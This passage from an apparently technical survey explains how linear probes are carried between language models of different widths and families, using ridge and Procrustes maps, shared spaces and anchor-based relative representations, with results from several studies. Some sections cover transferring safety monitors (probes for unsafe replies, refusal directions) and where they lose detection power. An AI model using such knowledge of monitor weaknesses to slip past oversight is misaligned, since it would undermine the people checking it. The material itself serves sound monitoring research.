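The offset is c = ā − Mb̄, where ā and b̄ are the average activations before centring. M has as many rows as A has coordinates and as many columns as B has, so the widths can differ. The method assumes only that A's coordinates are roughly linear functions of B's. However, M can have many entries to estimate, such as 8.4 million for widths of 4,096 and 2,048.

A *Procrustes map* allows only rotations and reflections. For models of equal width, the problem is

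minimise Σ ‖aᵢ − Rbᵢ‖² subject to RᵀR = I

A rotation does not change the length of bᵢ, so expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R, namely −2 tr(RᵀC). The best R therefore makes tr(RᵀC) as large as possible. Write the singular value decomposition of C as UDVᵀ, where D is diagonal with entries dₖ ≥ 0. Then

tr(RᵀC) = Σ dₖzₖₖ, where Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which gives

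R = UVᵀ

When the models have different widths, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the same formula with the thin singular value decomposition, which keeps only as many singular directions as the narrower model has coordinates. Padding the narrower model with zeros and solving the square problem gives the same map. If B is the wider model, the map must drop some of B's directions and rotates the rest without stretching them.

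Both solutions start from C. When α is very large, the ridge map is almost C/α, a shrunken copy of C. Procrustes instead keeps C's singular directions and sets all its singular values to 1, so it cannot correct for directions stretched in one model but not the other. However, it has far less freedom to fit noise.

That can be an advantage when pairs are scarce. Maiorca and colleagues fitted their maps on roughly as many examples as the activations had coordinates, so unpenalised least squares had almost no data to spare. On AG News, transferred accuracy was 62% with least squares and 66% with Procrustes. The figures were the same on DBpedia, which has 14 categories, where the classifiers scored 78% on their own encoders and 7% without a map. A more general affine map, fitted by gradient descent, did about as well as Procrustes on both datasets.

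### Canonical correlation and low-rank maps

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the second step of SVCCA, finds pairs of corresponding axes in the two models, which separate PCAs do not do. The researcher whitens each model's activations, then takes the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance between the two whitened sets. The k-th singular value, ρₖ, is the correlation between model A's scores and model B's scores on the k-th pair of axes.

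A researcher could train a probe on A's canonical scores and apply it to B's, but the two scores in a pair with a low ρₖ are only weakly correlated. Least squares automatically accounts for this by predicting A's score on canonical axis k as ρₖ times B's score, so weakly correlated axes contribute little. CCA also needs many more inputs than coordinates, or a strong penalty, which is why SVCCA first discards most directions.

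A *low-rank map* restricts M to a product PQ, where Q reduces B's activation to k numbers and P expands them to A's width. Using one assumes that whatever the models share fits into k directions. With k = 64 and widths of 4,096 and 2,048, the number of entries falls from 8.4 million to about 393,000. The map can miss the property's direction, because any probe carried through it must be a combination of Q's k rows.

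Differences in width impose a similar limit. Chen and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder transferred from a small model to a larger one can detect features only in a subspace whose dimension is at most the small model's width.

### The transport rule

A's probe takes activations in A's coordinates, so the map must go from B to A, even though the probe is transferred from A to B. If h_A ≈ Mh_B + c, substituting this into the probe's score, as in the earlier identity for affine maps, gives a probe for B with weights Mᵀw_A and offset b_A + w_A·c. The researcher can convert the probe once in this way or map every activation of B into A's space, and the scores are the same.

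For example, let A have two coordinates and B three, with

M = [[0, 1, 0], [2, 0, 0]], c = 0, w_A = (1, −1), b_A = 0, h_B = (0.5, 3, 7)

Mapping the activation gives Mh_B = (3, 1), which A's probe scores as 3 − 1 = 2. Transporting the probe gives Mᵀw_A = (−2, 1, 0), which scores the original activation as −1 + 3 + 0 = 2. B's third coordinate gets a weight of 0 because M's third column is zero.

A common mistake is to fit a map from A to B and push w_A through it as if it were an activation. In the example, a forward map that undoes M is

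F = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0], [0, 0]]

It gives Fw_A = (−0.5, 1, 0), which is about 37° away from the correct direction (cosine 0.8). This error can change the order of the scores. The activations (1, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 0) should score 1 and 2, but the wrong probe gives them 2.5 and 2.

This is because M doubles B's first coordinate. When that coordinate rises by 1, A's second coordinate rises by 2 and the score falls by 2, so the correct weight is −2. The forward map halves the weight instead of doubling it. If the 2 in M were a 1, M would only swap axes and drop the third. Its transpose would then undo it, and both routes would give (−1, 1, 0). In general, the two directions agree if the map is orthogonal, apart from a possible overall change of scale. Steering vectors do go through the forward map because they are displacements, not scores.

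Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters. They transported probes between three models using the correct rule, the forward ridge map, or a Procrustes map. The table shows the retained share for each method, in per cent, with truthfulness first and sentiment second in each cell.

| Source to target | Correct rule | Forward map | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81, 89 | 62, 84 | 80, 95 |
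| Llama to Gemma | 89, 86 | 10, −10 | 89, 57 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83, 91 | 74, 86 | 83, 95 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88, 91 | 10, 17 | 90, 76 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91, 91 | 83, 86 | 93, 93 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89, 91 | 87, 85 | 90, 93 |

The forward map did little harm in some pairs but made every transfer into Gemma fail. This is plausibly because a map that predicts Gemma's activations has large entries for Gemma's high-variance directions. A probe transferred through the map would put heavy weight on those directions, which carry little information about either property. A researcher who used the forward map by mistake could easily conclude that Gemma represents truthfulness differently from the other models.

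Procrustes did about as well as ridge in ten of the twelve cases, and did worse only when transferring sentiment into Gemma. Most of these transfers therefore need little more than a rotation, even though the models' activations differ enormously in scale.

### Through a shared space

Ten models would need 90 maps if each ordered pair had its own. Lee and Kondor describe a form of the transport rule that needs only one linear map per model, from that model into a common space. A concept is a linear score on that space. If Qₘ maps model m into the space and v holds the weights of the score, the probe for model m is Qₘᵀv.

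Kim and colleagues built a practical version in which each model has two adapters, one into the shared space and one back. They trained one probe per property on the mapped activations of four models combined. Over nine properties, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on held-out texts, compared with 0.963 for probes trained on each model separately. One set of probe weights can therefore work for all four models, at least with adapters that are not purely linear. All four models contributed training data for the probes, so the transfer to OLMo described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.959, is the stricter test.

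### Why a linear map might exist between different widths

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason to expect linear maps even in the middle layers, which the theorems about output scores do not cover. They suppose that models trained on the same data with the same tokeniser learn one universal set of features, and that each model stores a linear projection of it. Write z(x) for the universal representation of an input and P_A and P_B for the projections. Ignoring offsets,

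h_A = P_Aᵀz and h_B = P_Bᵀz

One can then go from B to A by reconstructing z from h_B as well as possible and applying A's projection:

M = P_Aᵀ(P_Bᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that loses information.

Bello and colleagues present the resulting relation as exact, but the projection into B discards part of z, and no map can recover that part. The relation is exact only if B keeps everything that A keeps, or if the discarded part never varies. The argument also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength. The argument is therefore better read as describing when maps should work than as proving that they will.

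For a probe to transfer, B only has to preserve the direction the probe uses, which is a much weaker requirement than being an exact map. The framework also suggests that probes should transfer more easily from a small model to a large one than the reverse, because the large model may keep features that the small one has dropped.

### Paired maps within a model family

Chen and colleagues fitted two affine maps at once, one up from the smaller model to the larger (U) and one down (D), by minimising the mean squared errors

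‖U(h_small) − h_large‖² + ‖D(h_large) − h_small‖² + α‖D(U(h_small)) − h_small‖² + α‖U(D(h_large)) − h_large‖²

The last two terms reward maps that undo each other. Separately fitted regressions don't undo each other, because each one shrinks its predictions towards the mean. If two standardised coordinates correlate at 0.8, the best slope is 0.8 in both directions, so mapping a value there and back multiplies it by 0.64. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and chose 1. They used activations from 180,000 web texts, far more than most studies of probes use.

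Round trips also show how much the difference in width matters. Mapping Gemma-2-9B's activations down to the width of Gemma-2-2B and back up raised the next-token loss from 2.36 to 2.66, compared with 3.28 in the earlier test that started from the small model's activations. So the narrower space can hold most of the information the large model uses, and the small model's activations apparently lack some of it. The comparison is imperfect because the maps were trained for the round trip and may send information through directions that the small model hardly uses.

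They also transferred sparse probes, which use only 1 to 50 autoencoder features, from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m on eight classification datasets. Without retraining, the transferred probes beat random features on most datasets but did poorly on code and on language identification. Retraining the classifier on the same transferred features raised accuracy almost to that of features from the larger model's own autoencoder. The map had therefore preserved the features, but the old weights and threshold no longer suited them.

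### Neutral text across families

Sadeghi and Becker provide the strongest evidence across model families. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 of their 16,000 Wikipedia texts, chose α on the rest, and then scored 2,938 answers and 1,000 reviews. The retained share ranged from 81% to 91% across all twelve combinations of model pair and property.

Each model's own probes are close to the maximum AUROC, so these shares understate the loss of separation. The twelve transfers kept 65% to 79% of the separation, measured by d′. For a third property, whether the model can answer a factual question, the models' own probes were weaker, and the transfers kept 89% to 96% of the AUROC above chance and 82% to 92% of the separation.

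The maps fitted only moderately well, explaining 48% to 70% of the variance on held-out neutral text and much less on the texts used to test the probes. Explained variance is thus a poor guide to whether a particular probe will transfer. The twelve results also come from only three models, so an oddity in any one model affects eight of the results.

### Classifiers and the strong-to-weak asymmetry

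Gorbett and Jana trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of one model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. They then fitted an affine map from a second model's embeddings to the first's and applied the frozen classifier to the mapped vectors. Across 16 combinations of models and datasets, the classifier was 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points less accurate on the mapped vectors than on its own model's embeddings. The largest loss was on TREC, a set of questions labelled by the type of answer they require. This was an easy test, because the maps were fitted on the same texts used to train the classifiers.

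Their test with output heads gave less consistent results. It used much the same set-up as the last-layer test in the depth sweep, again with 100 MMLU questions, but covered more models.

| Activations from (own score) | Output head from | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (70%) | Llama-3-8B | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B (58%) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70%) | Llama-3.2-1B | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (42%) | Qwen2.5-7B | 28% |
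| Llama-3-8B (58%) | Llama-3.2-1B | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (42%) | Llama-3-8B | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70%) | Gemma-3-270M | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B (58%) | Gemma-3-270M | 49% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that mapping from a strong model to a weak one works much better than the reverse. Much of this asymmetry disappears if we compare each score with the original score of the model that supplied the activations. Qwen's head cannot add knowledge that Llama-3.2-1B lacks, so the natural ceiling for that pair is 42%, not 70%. Strong models still lost less (0 to 9 points) than the weaker partners in the table (6 to 14 points). But with 100 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 5 points. In the depth sweep described earlier, Llama's activations also scored 58% in Qwen's head, with no loss.

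The output head corresponds to the probe, and the activations come from the target model. The asymmetry therefore suggests that a weak model's probe can work on a strong model, as expected from Bello and colleagues' framework. When a strong model's probe fails on a weak one, the weak model may not represent the property. Training a probe on the weak model itself would show whether it does.

### Five models and a retrieval test

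*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared four transformers with Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model that processes text without attention. All five models have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and come from different developers. The inputs were two separately written sets of short texts, and each text's activation was the average over its tokens.

They reduced each model to 100 principal components and then fitted a rotation Rₘ for every model towards a consensus G:

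minimise Σₘ ‖XₘRₘ − G‖², where G is the average of the rotated XₘRₘ

Here Xₘ holds model m's components, with one row per text. The algorithm alternates between solving the Procrustes problem for each model with G fixed and updating G. No single model serves as the reference.

The test compared a held-out text's vector from one model with 32 vectors from another model and picked the nearest. A match was correct if both vectors came from the same text, so guessing would succeed 3% of the time. At the final layer, the rotations averaged 91% and 93% accuracy on the two sets of texts, and separate least-squares maps averaged 82% and 85%. In the middle layers, least squares did better, with 56% to 67% accuracy compared with 26% to 40% for rotations.

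Each fit used only 128 texts, while four of the models have 2,048 coordinates. This puts least squares at a disadvantage and may explain why the rotations did better at the final layer. Least squares did better in the middle layers, which Gabriel and colleagues attribute to the models being less alike there. Scale could also contribute, since two components held at least 98% of the variance in the transformers' middle layers and may have determined most of the rotation.

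Unlike probing, retrieval requires no labels and depends on many directions at once, so it could fail even if a truthfulness probe transferred well. It could also succeed by matching topic and vocabulary even if a subtler property failed to transfer.

### Weak transfer in a LessWrong study

A solo researcher's study, posted on LessWrong, found that models from different families had much less in common. It compared six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 web texts, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA computes the similarity between every pair of inputs within each model, then measures how well the two resulting tables agree. It needs no fitted map, even when the models have different widths. The debiased version leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which would inflate the score. Unrelated models then average 0, and models with proportional tables score 1.

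| Models | Highest CKA over layer pairs | Average CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The scores across families are low but unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 500 random shuffles of the inputs produced a score as high. The score of 0.914 within the Llama family came from the earliest layers, where the shared tokeniser and similar embeddings make agreement unsurprising, but the final layers also reached 0.886.

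Probe transfer followed the same pattern. Between the two Llama models, a rank-128 map fitted on general text gave 97% accuracy at recognising sports news, compared with 98.6% for the target model's own probe. A rank-4 map gave about 50%, so four shared directions were not enough. For sentiment, a rank-256 map reached about 75%, compared with 86% for the target's own probe. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71% for sports news, 64% for toxicity and close to chance for sentiment.

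These results may not conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's, because the two studies measured different things. The LessWrong study reported accuracy rather than AUROC, and accuracy can drop just because the scores shift. It also tested probe transfer on only one pair of models from different families. Its results are a reason to doubt that every cross-family map will work, but they are weak evidence that the models lack shared directions.

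### Model size

Size is one possible explanation, since Sadeghi and Becker's models had 8 to 12 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana's results also fit this explanation, because every hybrid whose activations came from a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced poor text. But text generation requires a better map than probing does, and Gabriel and colleagues' small models matched well at the final layer.

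Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. In late layers, the debiased CKA between families averaged 0.76 for activations and 0.78 for the directions that most increase the model's tendency to produce each word. The score for these directions rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. If the same is true of activations, models of 1 to 3 billion parameters are already large enough to reach that plateau.

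The gap between 0.76 and 0.2 probably has more to do with the inputs. Murphy and Brostow represented each of 1,456 words by its average activation over many snippets ending in that word. Averaging removes most of the context and leaves the word's identity, which every language model has to encode. The LessWrong study used web texts, whose activations also reflect the preceding text. Outliers also affect CKA, since clipping extreme values raised Murphy and Brostow's score from 0.76 to 0.88. CKA scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same inputs and normalisation.

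Using the same number of principal components for every model can create a false effect of model size. *Linear operators between language model families*, a collection of fitted maps on Hugging Face, includes maps from four sizes of Qwen2.5. With 768 components for each size, the maps' explained variance fell from 0.580 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.547 for the 7-billion-parameter one. But 768 components hold 98.6% of the smaller model's variance and only 75.7% of the larger model's. With enough components to keep 85% of each model's variance, the maps' explained variance rose with size, from 0.512 to 0.572.

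In the same collection, an orthogonal map explained 0.22 of the variance and an unrestricted linear map explained 0.46, which appears to contradict the success of rotations elsewhere. Part of this difference may come from using variance explained as the measure. If two standardised coordinates correlate at 0.6, the best slope explains 0.36 of the variance, while a slope of 1, the only positive one a rotation allows, explains 0.20. Both slopes rank the inputs in the same order, so a probe on that coordinate would have the same AUROC with either.

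### Layer choice

Layer choice is a less likely explanation for the weak result. The LessWrong study tried 81 pairs of layers and used the pair with the highest CKA, layer 18 of Gemma and layer 23 of Qwen. If choosing layers this way had any effect, it should have favoured transfer. Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well without any such search.

Depth affects similarity, though. Among Gabriel and colleagues' models, the correlation between two models' tables of distances was 0.64 to 0.65 at the final layer but only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle of the network. High overall similarity also does not guarantee that a layer carries the property being probed. The LessWrong study tested only one pair of layers for each pair of models, so different layers might have given a better result.

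### The texts used to fit the map

The two studies used similar numbers of texts. The LessWrong maps had 10,000 texts for at most 2,304 input coordinates, and Sadeghi and Becker's had 12,800 for up to 4,096. The studies may differ more in how they paired activations. Gemma's tokeniser rarely splits text the same way as those of other model families, and Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by pairing only the last tokens of identical texts.

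One result in the LessWrong study suggests a problem with the fit. Between Gemma and Qwen, a map fitted on the news texts gave 50% accuracy at recognising sports news, compared with 71% for a map fitted on general text. A map should normally improve when its fitting texts resemble the test texts, as it did for the two Llama models on sentiment and toxicity. The researcher found the reversal puzzling. It could come from overfitting to a small set of task texts or from a shift in the scores.

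In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the choice of fitting text had a large effect on classification accuracy. They fitted maps between embedding models using Wikipedia and film reviews, then added 128 texts from the classification task. The table shows the range of accuracy across three pairs of models.

| Dataset (accuracy of guessing) | Classifier on its own model | Map from unrelated text | With 128 task texts added |
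|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (17%) | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |
| DBpedia (7%) | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| AG News (25%) | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| MNLI (33%) | 62–78% | 45–64% | 49–73% |

Maps fitted on unrelated text beat guessing on every dataset, so they captured structure that was not specific to the task. But they lost up to 46 percentage points, and a few task texts recovered most of the loss on three of the four datasets. Choosing among several categories requires the map to preserve several directions and offsets at once, which may be why these losses look much larger than Sadeghi and Becker's.

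Maps also fit less well on kinds of text they were not fitted on. In *Linear operators between language model families*, maps fitted on web text explained 0.440 of the variance on similar text, 0.389 on Wikipedia and 0.172 on code. Gabriel and colleagues fitted their shared space on prose and found that retrieval from groups of ten texts was 90% accurate for commands and lists but 30% for mathematical expressions. The presence of numbers did not explain the low score, since ordinary prose full of numbers still reached 81%. When they added code and foreign-language texts to the fit, accuracy on held-out texts of those kinds rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on prose fell by two points.

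To transfer a monitor for code, a researcher should therefore include unlabelled code in the fitting texts. Using the probe's own training texts is riskier, because the map may learn the property the probe detects.

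## Matching dimensions with distances to shared reference examples

Fitting a map between two models' coordinates can take thousands of paired texts. Researchers can instead describe each input by how similar its activation is to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs, called *anchors*. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. With k anchors, every model yields k coordinates regardless of its width, and coordinate 17 is always the similarity to anchor 17. A researcher can train a probe on one model's k coordinates and apply it to another's without fitting a map.

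Both models must still process the same anchors, so the method needs paired inputs, as a fitted map does. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), divides methods that use such pairs into those that give all models common coordinates, as relative representations do, and those that translate one model's activations directly into another's.

### Three anchors in two models

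The relative representation of an input x is the list

r(x) = (s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ)))

where a₁ to aₖ are the anchors and s measures similarity. Moschella and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between two activations, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖).

Suppose model A has two coordinates and model B has three:

| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cosine with x in A | Cosine with x in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
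| x | (3, 4) | (−2, 10, 11) | | |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Anchor 3 | (−3, 4) | (−14, −2, 5) | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In both models, x has the relative representation (0.6, 0.8, 0.28), even though the activations look unrelated. A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) on these coordinates therefore gives −0.2 in both.

The cosines agree because B's activations are A's plane tilted into three-dimensional space and enlarged three times. In general, let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and let c be a positive scale factor. Then UᵀU = I, so

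(cUu)·(cUv) = c² u·v

Both lengths also grow by a factor of c, so the cosine stays the same.

Other changes alter the angles. If A's second coordinate triples, x becomes (3, 12) and its relative representation becomes (0.24, 0.97, 0.88). Anchor 3 was the least similar to x and is now the second most similar. If every original activation instead shifts by (0, −4), the relative representation becomes (0.24, 0, −1).

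Moschella and colleagues acknowledge the problem with shifts but expect normalisation layers to keep activations centred. That is doubtful for Llama and Qwen models, whose RMS normalisation doesn't subtract a mean. Subtracting the anchors' mean activation in each model removes the shift exactly.

A ridge map fitted on enough pairs could undo both the stretch and the shift, but relative representations have no fitted step to do this. The transferred probe therefore works only if the two models already place inputs at similar angles to the anchors, at least in the combination of anchors that the probe uses. This makes a successful transfer stronger evidence of shared geometry than success with a ridge map. A failed transfer is weaker evidence against sharing, since the models may differ only by a stretch.

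With cosines, the probe's score can also be written as

Σⱼ wⱼ cos θⱼ = (Σⱼ wⱼâⱼ)·h/‖h‖

where θⱼ is the angle between h and anchor j's activation, and âⱼ is that activation scaled to unit length. In each model, the probe is thus a linear probe on unit-length activations, and its direction is a weighted sum of that model's own anchor vectors. It cannot use any direction outside the space they span.

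### Tests on words and text classifiers

Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words with 300 random anchors. A word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in raw coordinates and 0.86 in relative coordinates.

They also trained classifiers on the relative representations of one pretrained text model and applied them to other models. On TREC, a dataset of questions, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 88 on the classifier's own model and 76 on the others. Classifiers trained on raw activations scored 92 and 21. Using relative representations lowered the score slightly on the original model but made transfer possible.

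The anchors can be in different languages if they are translations of each other. A classifier of English reviews scored 83 on Spanish reviews when the anchors were translated reviews and 79 when they were parallel sentences from Wikipedia. The raw version scored 44, about chance. On Japanese reviews, the classifier scored only 66 with either kind of anchor.

### Monitors transferred without target labels

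Bakker and Louizos applied the method to language models and to properties of the models' own behaviour. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run each model on the same anchors, drawn at random from the training data, and join the activations from all layers into one long vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates.
2. Describe each example by its angular distance to every anchor, arccos(u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖)). They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.
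3. Train a logistic probe on these distances in the source model.
4. Freeze the probe, including the means and standard deviations used to scale its inputs, and apply it to the target's distances.

The trivia and safety experiments used six chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems to be useful, so the mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

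The trivia probes used the last token before the answer and predicted either the option the model would choose or the correct option. The safety probes predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would label a reply unsafe. For these, Bakker and Louizos computed the distances at each token of the reply and averaged them. The mathematics probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether its final answer would be correct.

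Each model served in turn as the target. To choose a source model without using target labels, Bakker and Louizos tested each candidate's probe on validation data from the other source models and picked the model whose probe had the highest average AUROC. The table gives AUROCs averaged over datasets and target models. The "own probe" here also uses distances to anchors.

| Property | Own probe | Average source | Chosen source | Retained share, chosen source |
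|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Correct option | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Correct solution in mathematics | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The shares would be about 82% for safety and 100% for mathematics if measured against ordinary probes on the target's raw activations. The mathematics share rises with this baseline because ordinary probes reached only 0.779 on mathematics.

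Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where raw transfer failed, transferred probes averaged 0.940, with 0.993 for the chosen option and 0.887 for the correct one. On safety, three of the four combinations of dataset and transfer direction gave 0.82 to 0.90, but Mistral's BeaverTails probe scored 0.429 on Llama. Mistral was the worst source for safety overall, averaging 0.664, while every other model averaged at least 0.82. Choosing the source by validation is a way to avoid such a weak probe.

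A high AUROC can also hide losses that matter for a monitor. With the threshold set to falsely flag 10% of safe replies, the models' own probes caught 82% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, while the transferred probes caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the other safety dataset, the figures were 66% and 53%.

Bakker and Louizos then tested three models outside the trivia and safety pool: OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. Probes for the correct option transferred well, scoring 0.90 to 0.94, but safety probes scored between 0.58 and 0.88. The lowest safety scores are imprecise because only 1% to 5% of these models' replies on BeaverTails were unsafe.

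### What the trivia probes may detect

A probe for the correct option could succeed by detecting which option the model is about to choose. The models answered 96% of two-option questions correctly in SciQ, 87% in MMLU and 69% in TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Transferred AUROC followed the same order, at 0.993, 0.962 and 0.731. Across the 36 combinations of target model and dataset version, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the transferred AUROC was 0.976.

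An experiment with three sizes of Llama fits this explanation. On MMLU questions, a probe from the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of only 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. If the probe mainly detects the chosen option, it should do better on a model that usually chooses correctly. The larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the smaller model. Bakker and Louizos suggest instead that this probe relies on finer distinctions that the smaller model lacks or encodes differently.

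Scoring the transferred probes only on two-option questions that the target model gets wrong would help show whether they detect the correct answer or the option the target chose. A probe that detects the chosen option would score well below 0.5 on these questions. The models' own probes reached 0.891 on TruthfulQA, so the models do contain information beyond their choice, but it is unclear how much of it transfers.

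### How many anchors, and which

The number of anchors matters little within the range tested. Going from 100 to 400 anchors changed transferred AUROC for the correct option by at most 0.012 on five of the six trivia versions. On two-option TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.727, possibly because a probe with 400 weights overfits the dataset's roughly 490 training examples. Larger sets of anchors did not help with more data either. With 3,000 to 10,000 MMLU examples, AUROC averaged 0.768 with 300 anchors and 0.747 with 1,000.

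Having too few anchors can lose information, because the probe can use only the space the anchors span. In image experiments by Moschella and colleagues, transfer was worst for classifiers trained on the only model that had more coordinates than there were anchors. They suggest that the number of anchors explains this, but the model also had a different architecture from the others.

It is less clear how closely the anchors must resemble the test data. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the dataset, safety probes scored 0.651 when transferred from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 in reverse. Test examples averaged 69° from their nearest anchor in the weaker direction and 68° in the stronger one. Such a small difference can hardly explain the gap in scores, and across all their tests, distance to the nearest anchor was only moderately related to performance.

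They also tried drawing half the anchors from each dataset, in a variant that averaged each anchor's activations over the model's own reply. This made the results in the two directions nearly equal when averaged over all sources. But with a chosen source, the average AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.704, so broader coverage did not reliably help.

### One layer or all layers

Joining all layers avoids having to match layers between models, but it did not clearly improve transfer. Bakker and Louizos compared it with anchor distances at a single relative depth, chosen on source validation data. Both methods scored 0.864 on BeaverTails. Joining the layers was better on Toxic-chat (0.836 versus 0.820), and the single layer was slightly better on mathematics (0.785 versus 0.780).

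The joined vector may also depend on fewer layers than it contains. Its dot product with an anchor's joined vector is

g(x)·g(a) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(x)‖ ‖h_ℓ(a)‖ cos θ_ℓ

where θ_ℓ is the angle at layer ℓ. Layers with longer activations therefore count for more. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, its cosine gets a hundred times the weight. Bakker and Louizos joined the layers without normalising them, so two models whose activations grow differently with depth would weight their layers differently. Scaling each layer to the same average length first would remove this difference.

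Joining layers appeared to help when a model was updated. In the fine-tuning tests on Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 AUROC, while probes using anchor distances over six joined layers lost at most 0.012. Probes using anchor distances at single layers lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than the ordinary ones, so the anchors alone cannot explain the improvement. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers would show whether the anchors are needed.

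### When anchor identities are partly unknown

The method assumes that the researcher knows which anchor in one model corresponds to which in the other. *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, by Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), relaxes this assumption for word vectors and image models. Their method starts from 15 known pairs and finds approximate counterparts for 300 anchors. They report results comparable to or better than those with all 300 true pairs.

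Bakker and Louizos also tested matching without telling the algorithm which anchors corresponded. They gave a matching algorithm only the angular distances among the 600 safety anchors in each model, with one model's anchors in random order. The algorithm first described each anchor by the distribution of its distances to the others, then adjusted the matching to make the two tables of distances agree as closely as possible. It matched 20.7% of anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching.

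Probes transferred through this matching had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 for the true matching and 0.548 for random ones. Although most anchors were matched wrongly, the probes kept 87% of the above-chance AUROC they had with the true matching. This is probably because the algorithm often mistook an anchor for another with a similar meaning, and the distances to such anchors carry much the same information.

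Results differed widely between model pairs, which the average doesn't show. On Toxic-chat, the algorithm recovered 46.8% of identities within a model family but only 5.3% across families, where AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.688. Knowing the true pairs can therefore still matter a great deal across families.

### Carrying behavioural directions to an unseen model

Anchors can also be used to map a direction into a new model's own coordinates for steering, as Kim and Han (2026) do in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They use one layer from each model and call the common coordinates the *anchor coordinate space*. Their 300 anchors come from 15 general benchmarks, and they subtract the anchors' mean activation before computing cosines, which removes the problem with shifts.

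For a behaviour such as refusal, they compute the difference of class means v in each source model and take its cosine with every centred anchor vector. Averaging these lists over the source models gives 300 numbers, c₁ to c₃₀₀. The direction in the new model is then

v_new = Σⱼ cⱼb̂ⱼ

where b̂ⱼ is the new model's centred activation for anchor j, scaled to unit length. The new model has to process only the anchors.

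This formula is closely related to ridge regression. With one source model, v_new points along Cᵀv, where C is the matrix of how the two models' anchor coordinates vary together. The transport rule for a ridge map gives (S + αI)⁻¹Cᵀv, which points the same way when the penalty α is very large. The forward map, which is the right one for steering vectors, also gives this direction when α is very large. Kim and Han's direction can therefore be used for both probing and steering, but it lacks the factor (S + αI)⁻¹, which corrects for directions with unusually high variance in the new model.

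The experiments covered ten behaviours and topics on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, and held out each model in turn. In the anchor coordinate space, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the first four models but only 0.19 between Gemma and the others. Probes trained on the other models' anchor coordinates reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 on the first four models (0.95 on average) and 0.74 on Gemma. Using 75 anchors instead of 600 lowered the AUROC on Mistral only from 0.959 to 0.952.

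The detection scores for mathematics, factual questions and toxicity are easier to achieve than they appear, because the positive and negative examples come from different datasets and a probe can succeed by recognising the dataset. These scores were 0.99 to 1.00 on the first four models. Sentiment and emotion, whose examples each come from a single dataset, scored 0.88 and 0.77.

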